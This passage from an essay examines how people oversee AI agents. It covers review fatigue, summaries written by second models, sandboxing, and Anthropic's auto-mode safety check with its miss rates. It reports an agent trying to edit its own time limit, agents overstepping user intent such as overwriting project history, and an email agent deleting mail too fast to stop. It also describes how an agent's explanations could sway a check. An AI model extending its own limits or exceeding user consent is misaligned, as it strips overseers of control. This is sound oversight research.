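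A 20-minute run was long for early 2026. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, although the 99.9th percentile had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. An agent that runs for 45 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention has a fan-out of only 2.5.

Fan-out's biggest weakness is that it measures how many agents a person can keep busy, not how many they can oversee. An agent that never requests input has an unlimited fan-out, however many mistakes it makes. The operator must also be able to find the errors in the 4 minutes. In the last Magentic-UI study, participants spent nearly 4 minutes on each answer and still missed almost half of the wrong ones.

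Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents outpace their reviewers. It can go unnoticed for a long time because the reviews still take place and the records still show approvals, even though the quality of the reviews has fallen.

### Summaries written by other models

An operator could supervise more agents with the same amount of attention by having another model read their traces and report what matters. Faas and colleagues suggest grouping similar conversations and summarising the assistant's behaviour in each group, which would also make the tutors' work less repetitive. They note that this depends on how accurate the summaries are.

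Summaries can be worth having even when they omit many of the errors. Suppose an operator oversees 50 runs, ten of which contain a serious error. If the operator has time to read five full traces chosen at random, they will come across one of those ten on average. If they could instead read a summary of every run in the same time, and the summaries included six of the ten errors, they could find six.

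The four remaining errors may all be of a kind that the summarising model does not recognise, and an operator who reads only summaries may never learn that this kind exists. Five full traces chosen at random would have about a 35% chance of including at least one of these errors. It therefore makes sense to read some full traces even when the summaries seem good. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend checking summaries against the raw record of actions to find where the two differ.

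An accurate summary can still leave out what the operator needs to know. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes how Sakana AI's agent, the AI Scientist, responded when its experiments ran past a time limit. It tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. If such an edit succeeded, "Completed the experiment after adjusting the settings" would be a fair summary of the run, but few readers would guess that the agent had extended its own time limit.

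An operator who reads a second model's summary of an agent's work has two systems to understand. They need to know what the second model reads, what it tends to omit and whether it just repeats the agent's account. Anthropic faced this last problem with its automatic check on Claude Code's actions. The check reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. It performed worse when it also had the agent's messages and the results of its tools. A summary has a different purpose and probably needs those results, but its designers could have it give the agent's actions priority over the agent's account of them.

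The operator's judgement can also come to depend on the summaries. Someone who knows a project only through a model's reports has little else to judge those reports by.

### Spending attention well

The best-supported remedy is to ask people less often. One way is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can act freely because it cannot affect anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an 84% reduction in Claude Code's requests from sandboxing. Sandboxing works only if somebody has set the boundary correctly.

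Another is auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, which became the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code in August 2026. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment with the testers. Human reviewers caught only six that it missed, so also requiring their approval would have stopped very few more. Willison agrees that the check is better than constant approval requests but points out that 11% of the commands still got through.

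The check did less well on harder cases. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In these misses, it usually identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as something the user had consented to. Anthropic's example is that a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. The company accepts that the check may be worse than careful human review of every action, and still recommends human review where the stakes are high.

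The check also returns control to the user after it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user then has to judge difficult cases after a long period with nothing to approve, which is the position Bainbridge described.

Ranking actions by their consequences helps save attention for such cases. Auto mode lets an agent read files and edit the user's project without review, because reading changes nothing and the user can inspect the edits later. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. An agent with that rate would request approval about 80 times in every 10,000 actions if it asked only about irreversible ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that each request should show whether the user could recover from the action. Such a ranking can still miss harm that builds up slowly. For example, a wrong note in an agent's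 memory file is easy to undo, but only if somebody notices it.

Regular practice counters the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or at least use a simulator. Because a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than responses to particular faults. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. Someone with an email agent could sort their own inbox one day a week, which would also show them what the agent had been deciding for them.

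Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The two positions are compatible if the planted error appears only in what the reviewer sees, as in the experiment with the testers, where approving the dangerous command did not run it. However, employers could misuse the results to rate staff, and reviewers who know that most errors are planted may take a real one less seriously.

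*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's idea to the field's own standard remedies, such as training, procedures and better design, which can also worsen the problem they are meant to solve. For example, each permission request is a sensible precaution, but hundreds of them teach people to click "approve".

None of this helps an operator who lacks the time or the authority to act. Passi and Singh, who studied the use of agents in a computational biology laboratory, argue that an organisation should assign oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. Otherwise, the overseer is mainly there to take the blame. Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers should not benefit when the agent's work is approved, and that employers should not judge them by how much they approve. These measures cost money, which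 reduces the savings that make agents attractive.

Some failures happen too fast for any operator to respond, however skilled and well supported. Bainbridge thought the response to these had to be automatic and reliable. If engineers could not achieve that and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process. Summer Yue's agent was deleting mail faster than she could reach her computer. The owner of an email agent can do the equivalent of not building the process fairly easily, by letting the agent move messages to the trash but not erase them permanently.
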